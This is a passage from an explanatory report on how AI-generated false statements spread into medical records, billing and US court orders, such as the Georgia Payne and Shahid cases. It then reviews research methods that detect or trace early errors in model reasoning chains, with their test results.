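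Doctors were copying errors from old notes into new ones before AI scribes existed. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that AI errors may be harder to notice because they are more uniform, which would make them more likely to pass into later uses of the record. Billing is one such use. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* warns that generated text can express more diagnostic certainty than the evidence supports, or omit a qualifier that expressed doubt. For example, if "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia", a coder may bill for pneumonia, and the code may then look like independent confirmation of the diagnosis. Both papers describe plausible ways errors could spread, but neither measures how often this happens.

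### Invented precedents in court orders

Court orders are easier to trace because lawyers' filings, the order and the appeal are usually public. An order cites earlier decisions as reasons for its conclusion, so an invented decision is a false premise. A lawyer can introduce one because judges in many US state courts commonly have lawyers draft their orders, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025).

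The clearest example is the Georgia murder case of Hannah Payne, who asked for a new trial after a court sentenced her to life in prison plus 13 years. The prosecutor, Deborah Leslie, opposed the request with a brief that cited nonexistent cases and real cases that did not support her argument, according to the state Supreme Court's opinion in *Payne v. State* (Land, 2026). Leslie also drafted an order for the trial judge. Law & Crime, a legal news site, reports that her draft had 37 pages and the order the judge issued had 33. Somebody had therefore shortened the text, but nine citations in the issued order, dated 12 September 2025, were still to cases that either didn't exist or did not support the point, according to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces.

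Payne appealed, and Leslie filed another brief with citations that did not support her claims. At the hearing on 18 March 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson asked her about the trial court's order. Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* reports that she said someone had revised her draft. Peterson replied that the nonexistent cases were already in her first brief. Two days later, the court ordered an explanation, and on 27 March Leslie acknowledged using AI software to draft the briefs and the proposed order. She also identified 12 more citations. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that these came from AI and that nobody had independently verified them.

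The AI software produced the false citations, but people were responsible for every later step. Leslie filed the citations without checking them and included them in the draft order, and the judge issued an order that still contained them. On 5 May 2026, the Supreme Court threw out the order and suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months.

The justices did not decide whether Payne deserved a new trial. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Supreme Court vacates Hannah Payne ruling tied to AI errors*, the trial court must rule again without the flawed citations, and The Initial Report (2026) adds that neither side may draft the new order. This resembles the experiments in which researchers correct a false premise and let a model rewrite the rest. If the trial court denies the request again based on real cases, the invented ones may not have determined the first result. The comparison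 is imperfect because a judge who has already ruled may be inclined to rule the same way.

Something similar had happened a year earlier in a divorce case from the same state. Nimat Shahid wanted to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he gave notice of the case by publication. According to the Georgia Court of Appeals opinion, *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), the husband's lawyer, Diana Lynch, answered with seven citations to cases that do not appear to exist. Two of those citations reappeared in the order denying Shahid's request, and the order names Lynch as the person who prepared it.

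Shahid pointed out the two invented cases on appeal. Lynch's reply did not address them and cited 15 cases, of which seven were invented and four had nothing to do with her argument. She cited one of the invented cases to support her request for legal fees. On 30 June 2025, the court threw out the order, required a new hearing and imposed a penalty of $2,500, the most it could. But Watkins made no finding about who put the false cases in the order and could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief.

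Court staff can also introduce false text. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Called Out for Nonfactual Rulings Admit to Use of AI* reports that an intern for a federal judge in New Jersey did legal research with ChatGPT, and a clerk for a federal judge in Mississippi drafted with the AI tool Perplexity. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the resulting orders misquoted state law, named people not involved in the case and attributed invented quotes to defendants. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that both judges withdrew their rulings.

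A false citation is easier to detect than a false medical history because anyone with access to a legal database can search for a case, and the opposing side has a strong reason to do so. Often nobody has a similar reason to check a patient's history. Even so, the false citations in *Payne* remained from the first brief all the way to the state's highest court.

### Why known cases don't give a rate

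These cases show that, outside the laboratory, models can invent facts, people can overlook them or lose the correction, and institutions can act on the result. Estimating how often this happens also requires the number of summaries, notes and filings in which it could have happened, and the number of errors that nobody noticed.

Known cases are also skewed toward errors that are easy to notice. "Health City" is an absurd address, and a healthy man in his twenties would be surprised to get a diabetic screening letter. An older patient who already takes several medications might not question the same letter. The NHS employee who spoke to Nolan similarly said that many elderly or less literate patients may not know that anything is wrong. The errors most likely to become public may therefore differ from the ones most likely to do harm.

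Published cases are probably a small fraction of the total, given that most of the clinicians whom Kim and colleagues surveyed had encountered medical hallucinations. The number of reports also depends on how often people notice errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 false statements enter patients' records, someone notices 50 of them, and one in ten of those leads to a report, for a total of five. If clinicians become twice as good at noticing errors, there will be ten reports, although the models are no worse.

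Regulation also affects reporting, because makers of medical devices generally have to tell the regulator about serious incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that the NHS uses 27 AI scribes and that none is regulated as a medical device, though Anima Health described its own scribe as a registered device in 2025. Incidents involving tools outside these rules may come to light only if a patient complains, a journalist investigates or a clinician files a report.

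In August 2026, ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, gave healthcare providers another way to report AI-related risks by extending its reporting network to cover them (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reports from many hospitals can reveal patterns that no single hospital would notice, such as one product repeatedly dropping the word "no". They can't be used to calculate an error rate unless someone also counts how often people use the product, and a rise in reports could simply mean that more clinicians have heard of the network.

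To measure how often errors spread, researchers could start from a random sample of summaries, as Bodanki and colleagues did, and trace each false statement into later notes, billing codes and prescriptions. They would need the original source, the model's draft and every later version. The London case could be reconstructed because the patient requested his full record and the false entry still had Annie's name on it. If a doctor copies an AI-written sentence into a note without such a label, a colleague who later finds it false may assume a person made the mistake and so have no reason to report it as an AI error.

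## Tests of methods that find or stop an early error

Researchers have tried to stop early errors in the text a model receives, at each reasoning step, across the whole chain, and at the conclusion. Many of their tests measure only how often a method finds an error, which isn't enough to show that the diagnosis improves. Even when Feng and colleagues gave models the right equations partway through a chain, the models still often reached wrong answers.

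### Checks on what enters the next stage

The simplest measure is to warn the model in the prompt that the information may be wrong. In the Mount Sinai experiment, this warning made the models elaborate less on invented details, but it didn't identify the false detail. A more ambitious approach is to find the false statement and remove it before the model reads any further.

Mishra (2026), in *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, describes a program for this called CHARM. It works with systems that answer a question in five stages: they formulate a query, retrieve documents, reason about them, use other software and write the answer. Each stage receives the output of the one before. Mishra defines a *cascading hallucination* by four conditions:

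1. The output of one stage contains a factual error.
2. The next stage receives this output as valid.
3. The output of that next stage is coherent with what it received, but false.
4. The error does not shrink. If εᵢ is the size of the error at stage i, then |εᵢ₊₁| ≥ |εᵢ|.

Mishra describes the fourth condition as requiring the error to grow from stage to stage, but the ≥ in the formula also allows an error that merely persists. The formula is more useful, because the false history in the apixaban case doesn't become more false between step 1 and step 4, yet it still leads to an unnecessary prescription. Mishra also calls rising confidence a core property of these cascades, although none of the four conditions includes it.

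CHARM gives the output of each stage three scores between 0 and 1. The first is high if the documents retrieved at the start don't support the output. The second is high if the meaning of the text has drifted between stages, and the third if the model's confidence has risen more than its earlier confidence would predict. CHARM combines them as

p = 0.4 × fact score + 0.4 × drift score + 0.2 × confidence score

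and stops the system if p is at least 0.55. No score can trigger a stop alone, since even the maximum fact score contributes only 0.4. This guards against false alarms, but it could be a weakness in the apixaban case. Dropping the word "no" changes a text so little that the drift score might stay near zero. Even with the highest possible fact score, CHARM would then stop the system only if the confidence score reached 0.75.

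After a stop, CHARM tries one of four repairs, depending on the stage and the scores:

| Repair | Share of detected errors it resolved |
|---|---|
| Retrieve documents again with a changed query | 88.4% |
| Check any output with low confidence before passing it on | 74.1% |
| Have a second model check the claim | 95.2% |
| Return to the last clean stage and run the rest again | 91.7% |

The last two repairs rely on a clean context. The second model sees only the original question and the doubtful claim, so the first model's reasoning can't influence it. Restarting from a clean stage removes the error together with everything built on it. The repairs can't be ranked by their percentages, because CHARM used each one in different situations.

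Mishra tested CHARM by planting errors in 1,500 runs with GPT-4o, on questions that require facts from several documents. CHARM detected 89.4% of these errors no later than one stage after they entered, and it wrongly flagged 5.3% of clean runs. The share of wrong final answers was 82.1% lower than in runs without any detection. These results may not hold for errors that the model makes on its own.

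The improvement is surprisingly large. An 82.1% reduction means that at most 17.9% of answers were wrong with CHARM, even if every answer was wrong without it. That is a low error rate for such questions, especially since answers had to match the reference exactly. Mishra may have mostly used questions that GPT-4o answers correctly when nobody plants an error.

Mishra also tested CHARM on 50 runs in which GPT-4o had failed without a planted error. CHARM flagged 38, and manual inspection confirmed a cascade in 34. The test was small and measured only detection. It couldn't measure false alarms because all 50 runs had failed.

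None of these tests involved patients. In a clinic, the patient's record would take the place of the retrieved documents. A check against the record could catch a misread note, but not a false entry in the record itself.

### Checks on each step

A *step verifier*, also called a process reward model, judges every step in a reasoning chain. *ScalePRM* (2025) contrasts it with an outcome verifier, which judges only whether the final answer is correct. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that an outcome verifier misses. Step 5 of one reasoning chain contains an invented result for AFP, a substance in the blood that can indicate certain tumours. Steps 8 and 9 use this result, yet the final diagnosis, a tumour called an immature teratoma, is correct.

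To train a step verifier, researchers need chains with a label for every step. Zheng and colleagues started from correct chains for medical questions and had language models plant 14 types of error, for instance by inventing a finding, changing a number or deleting a safety check. Eighty-six physicians reviewed the results. The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, to give a probability at the end of each step that the step is correct. Training lowers the sum

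−log P(right label for step 1) − log P(right label for step 2) − …

The verifier adds about 0.1 to this sum when it assigns the right label a probability of 0.9, but 2.3 when it assigns a probability of 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. After training, the verifier flags every step to which it assigns less than a 50% probability of being correct.

Zheng and colleagues tested this verifier on 6,500 chains with planted errors and compared it with other models. The last column of the table averages two F1 scores, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising correct ones.

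| Verifier | Wrong steps flagged | First wrong step flagged | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained on planted errors | 75.7% | 92.3% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.4, with instructions only | 79.0% | 83.0% | 75.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with instructions only | 82.5% | 83.4% | 73.7 |
| Med-PRM | 83.8% | 65.8% | 56.1 |
| QwQ-32B, with instructions only | 85.7% | 89.9% | 39.0 |

QwQ-32B found the most wrong steps but had the lowest balanced score, because it accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps. Med-PRM, a verifier by Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), compares each step with medical sources that it retrieves. It also found many errors but often flagged correct steps as wrong.

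False alarms matter because most steps in a chain are usually correct. Suppose a verifier has a *specificity* of 95%, meaning it accepts 95% of correct steps. A chain of 20 steps with one bad step contains 19 correct ones, so the verifier raises 19 × 0.05 = 0.95 false flags on average. If it catches the bad step 80% of the time, fewer than half of its flags are correct. In a chain of 20 correct steps, the probability of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, if the flags are independent, so a system that restarted after every flag would restart most such chains.

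The trained verifier did better than this calculation suggests. In chains with errors, it accepted 95.2% of the correct steps, almost exactly the specificity in the example. The error-free chains had about eight steps each, so at the same rate about a third of them should have received a false flag, but only 2.0% did. In the chains with errors, most false flags seem to have come after the first error, since the verifier flagged the first error without an earlier false flag in 89.0% of these chains. A flag from this verifier is therefore a good sign that the chain contains an error, even if the flagged step is correct.

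The verifier was worst at finding omissions. It found 97.5% of errors in numbers but only 68.8% of missing safety checks and 53.4% of missing prerequisites. The ECG missing from the apixaban trace is one such prerequisite. An omission is probably harder to find because no sentence in the chain is false.

These results come from planted errors of the same kinds as those in the training data, so the detection rates may be lower for errors that models make themselves. When trained on labels that physicians had not reviewed, the verifier missed more errors and raised false alarms in 5.6% of error-free chains, compared with 2.1% when trained on reviewed labels, averaged over three training runs.

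Better detection led to only slightly better answers. Zheng and colleagues had three models write 64 reasoning chains for each question in two medical collections, then used a verifier's step scores to weight the chains' votes. Accuracy was 0.24 to 1.10 percentage points higher than with an ordinary majority vote. Using only the chain the verifier rated best was less accurate than the ordinary vote in five of six comparisons. Voting may already remove many of the errors that a verifier could catch, and a chain without a detectable error can still end in the wrong answer.

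Developers can also use step scores during training, so that a model learns to make fewer errors. *FaithMed* (2026) rewards a model for each step in which it searches for medical evidence, appraises it or applies it well. *Beyond Outcome Verification* scores steps with fixed rules instead of a trained verifier. It trains models to assess the risk of bias in medical studies, a task for which guidelines prescribe the criteria and the order of decisions. F1 scores were up to 6.5% higher than with training that rewarded only the outcome.

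### Tracing a visible mistake back to its origin

A step verifier that reads from the beginning can miss an early error because the error still looks plausible at that point. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (September 2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues describe a reasoning chain about a ten-year-old boy who recently developed diabetes and needs daily insulin. The question is what is damaging the insulin-producing cells in his pancreas. His symptoms suggest type 1 diabetes, in which the immune system attacks these cells.

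Step 2 makes a claim about the cause that nothing so far supports. Steps 3 and 4 add plausible details about inherited risk and immune cells. Only step 5 contains an obvious mistake, the phrase "furosemide-producing beta cells". Furosemide is a drug that increases urine production, and beta cells produce insulin. A forward check attributed the error to step 5, but the researchers had labelled step 2 as the first error.

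If a system restarted from step 4, it would keep the unsupported claim. It is less clear whether the example shows an error spreading, because an unsupported claim about the cause doesn't explain why the model wrote "furosemide" instead of "insulin". Step 5 may contain a separate error.

To find the origin, Wang and colleagues developed PRO (Progression-aware Reasoning Origin). It needs no training and works by giving an existing language model a series of instructions:

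1. For each step, the model checks whether the step follows from the question and the steps accepted so far. It also checks whether the step is a sound basis for the next one.
2. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks again. The first step that still has a problem becomes the *detector position*.
3. The model reads the whole chain and proposes up to five steps where the error might have begun. PRO makes sure that the detector position is among them.
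4. For each candidate, the model rewrites the step and checks whether the repaired version fits what comes before and after.
5. The model compares the candidates, including the results of these repairs, and selects one as the origin.

Wang and colleagues prove that the first step to fail either check in item 1 can't come later than the first step to fail the forward check alone, because adding a second check can flag more steps but can't clear any. The earlier flagged step may not be an error, so the later stages are still needed.

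The researchers compared PRO with three other methods. *Holistic verification* reads the whole chain once. PARC, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, identifies the premises of each step and checks the step against them. GoV (Graph of Verification) checks blocks of reasoning from beginning to end. The medical test used 450 chains, half with a planted error. The mathematical test used 400 solutions in which people had marked the first error. The table gives the results with Qwen2.5-32B as the underlying model.

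| Method | Medicine: first error located | Medicine: correct chains accepted | Mathematics: first error located | Mathematics: correct chains accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 17.8% | 98.7% | 45.9% | 98.5% |
| PARC | 25.3% | 88.0% | 58.0% | 83.9% |
| GoV | 27.6% | 81.8% | 68.1% | 94.8% |
| PRO | 40.0% | 71.1% | 68.1% | 94.3% |

PRO located far more errors in medicine than the other methods, but it also rejected more correct chains. Its highest rate of locating medical errors was 42.2%, with DeepSeek-V3.2. Holistic verification located slightly more with that model, 44.9%, but accepted only a third of the correct chains. In mathematics, PRO had no advantage with Qwen2.5-32B but did somewhat better than GoV with the other three models.

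These medical results are too weak for routine use. If 100 of 1,000 reasoning chains contained an error, PRO with Qwen2.5-32B would find where the error began in 40 of them and wrongly reject about 260 of the 900 correct chains. The trained verifier of Zheng and colleagues located the first error much more often in its own test, which used errors planted in a similar way. Training on such errors may help more than improving the search procedure, although the two tests used different chains.

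Two further results support searching backwards. In an arithmetic task with adjustable length, PRO and GoV scored almost the same on the shortest problems (98.4 and 99.4), but PRO scored higher on the longest (56.5 and 46.6). An error in a long chain can spread through more steps before it becomes visible. In mathematics, PRO located only 44.9% of errors when Wang and colleagues removed the final comparison of candidates, fewer than a basic version without any of PRO's additions (56.3%). Detecting an error apparently helps little unless the method also finds where it began.

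PRO rewrites suspicious steps only to test them. Wang and colleagues didn't let a model continue from the repaired step, so their experiments show that PRO locates errors better, but not that it leads to better conclusions.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that draws the dependencies between the steps of a reasoning trace and leaves a person to find where an error began. A language model first splits the trace into sentences and identifies the premises of each one. The tool checks factual claims by searching the web. To check logic, it translates the premises and the conclusion into formulas and gives them to Z3, a program that tests whether formulas are consistent.

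The diagram marks wrong steps in red. A step that looks correct but depends on a wrong one, much like steps 3 and 4 of the apixaban trace, gets a red outline. A reader can select the final answer and follow the red lines back to the first mistake. One participant in the user study examined a trace in which the model first gave baseball statistics with the caveat "but I'm not sure", then repeated them as fact in later steps without any new evidence.

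Chen and colleagues tested the automatic checks on 13 traces with 1,171 checkable sentences. The checks found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of their flags were correct. GPT-5, simply told to look for errors, found 66%, and 43% of its flags were correct. The researchers deliberately accepted more false alarms because a user can dismiss a false flag more easily than search a long trace for a missed error. For example, the tool flags a factual claim whenever the web search finds no sources or conflicting ones.

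In the user study, 16 people used the tool on two traces each, in sessions of about 50 minutes. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 6.25 for locating wrong steps and 5.44 for showing clearly how errors spread. Some found the diagram hard to read when many lines crossed, and one said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning".

No group read the same traces as plain text, so the study can't show how much the diagram helped. The ratings also measure opinions rather than how many errors people found. The participants came from fields such as finance, engineering and mathematics, but none came from clinical medicine. ReasonDiag doesn't correct errors, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether it leads to better conclusions.

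### Checks on the conclusion

Asking the same model to review its answer takes the least compute of any check. Mishra compared CHARM with this kind of self-review. GPT-4o flagged 12.8% of the runs with a planted error and 14.5% of the clean runs, so a flag was not evidence of an error. Self-review reduced wrong final answers by 8.4%.

Mishra attributes this failure to confirmation bias. The answer follows from the earlier text, which is still in the model's context when it reviews the answer. The comparison used only one model, from 2024, and newer models may review their work better. But Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often failed to repair their own reasoning without outside feedback. Asking about single claims in a new conversation, as Zhang, Press and colleagues did, looks more promising than asking whether the whole answer is right.

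Another method is to have the model write several chains and compare them. Suppose each chain has a 30% chance of reaching the same wrong answer, independently of the others. A majority of five chains is then wrong only 16% of the time. If the mistake instead occurs in either all five chains or none, the majority is still wrong 30% of the time.

Voting can even make results worse. If each chain had a 70% chance of reaching the same wrong diagnosis for a patient with an unusual disease, a majority of five chains would be wrong 84% of the time. Agreement between chains shows only that the model tends to give that answer, so a doctor shouldn't treat it as a second opinion.

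Mishra also tested SelfCheckGPT, which compares several samples of a model's output and treats disagreement as a sign of hallucination. It detected 24.3% of the planted errors and reduced wrong answers by 18.5%. In many of these runs, the error was in a retrieved document or an earlier stage, so all the samples probably contained it.

A verifier can help by removing bad chains before the vote. *MAPLE* (2026) gives each medical chain the score of its worst step, because one wrong step can invalidate the conclusion. This rule suits error cascades, but a single false alarm can also remove a sound chain.

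Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe a verifier called Med-TIV that labels a whole chain correct or incorrect. While checking a chain, it searches medical abstracts and textbooks, and it can search again as new questions come up. It learned from chains with one label each, so nobody had to mark individual steps. For each exam question, a model writes up to 32 chains, and only those that Med-TIV accepts count in the vote on the answer. The table gives accuracy on examination questions from MedQA.

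| Model that wrote the chains | One chain | Ordinary vote | Vote among accepted chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.0% | 66.4% | 75.3% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.2% | 75.3% | 76.0% |

Both voting methods improved the final answers of all three models. But adding verification to the ordinary vote raised accuracy by almost nine percentage points for the weakest model and by less than one for the strongest. Part of the large gain may come from the verifier's own knowledge. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built it on Llama 3.1 8B, which answers 70.9% of these questions correctly on its own, far more than Qwen2.5-7B does. A verifier that can answer a question correctly can reject a chain with a wrong answer even if it doesn't find the faulty step.

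Searching for evidence seems to have improved accuracy only slightly. In a separate comparison with Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy was 69.6% with a trained verifier that couldn't search and 70.5% with one that could. Search might help more with rare diseases or new drugs, if the sources cover them. But medical abstracts and textbooks contain nothing about the individual patient, so searching them can't expose a misread patient note.
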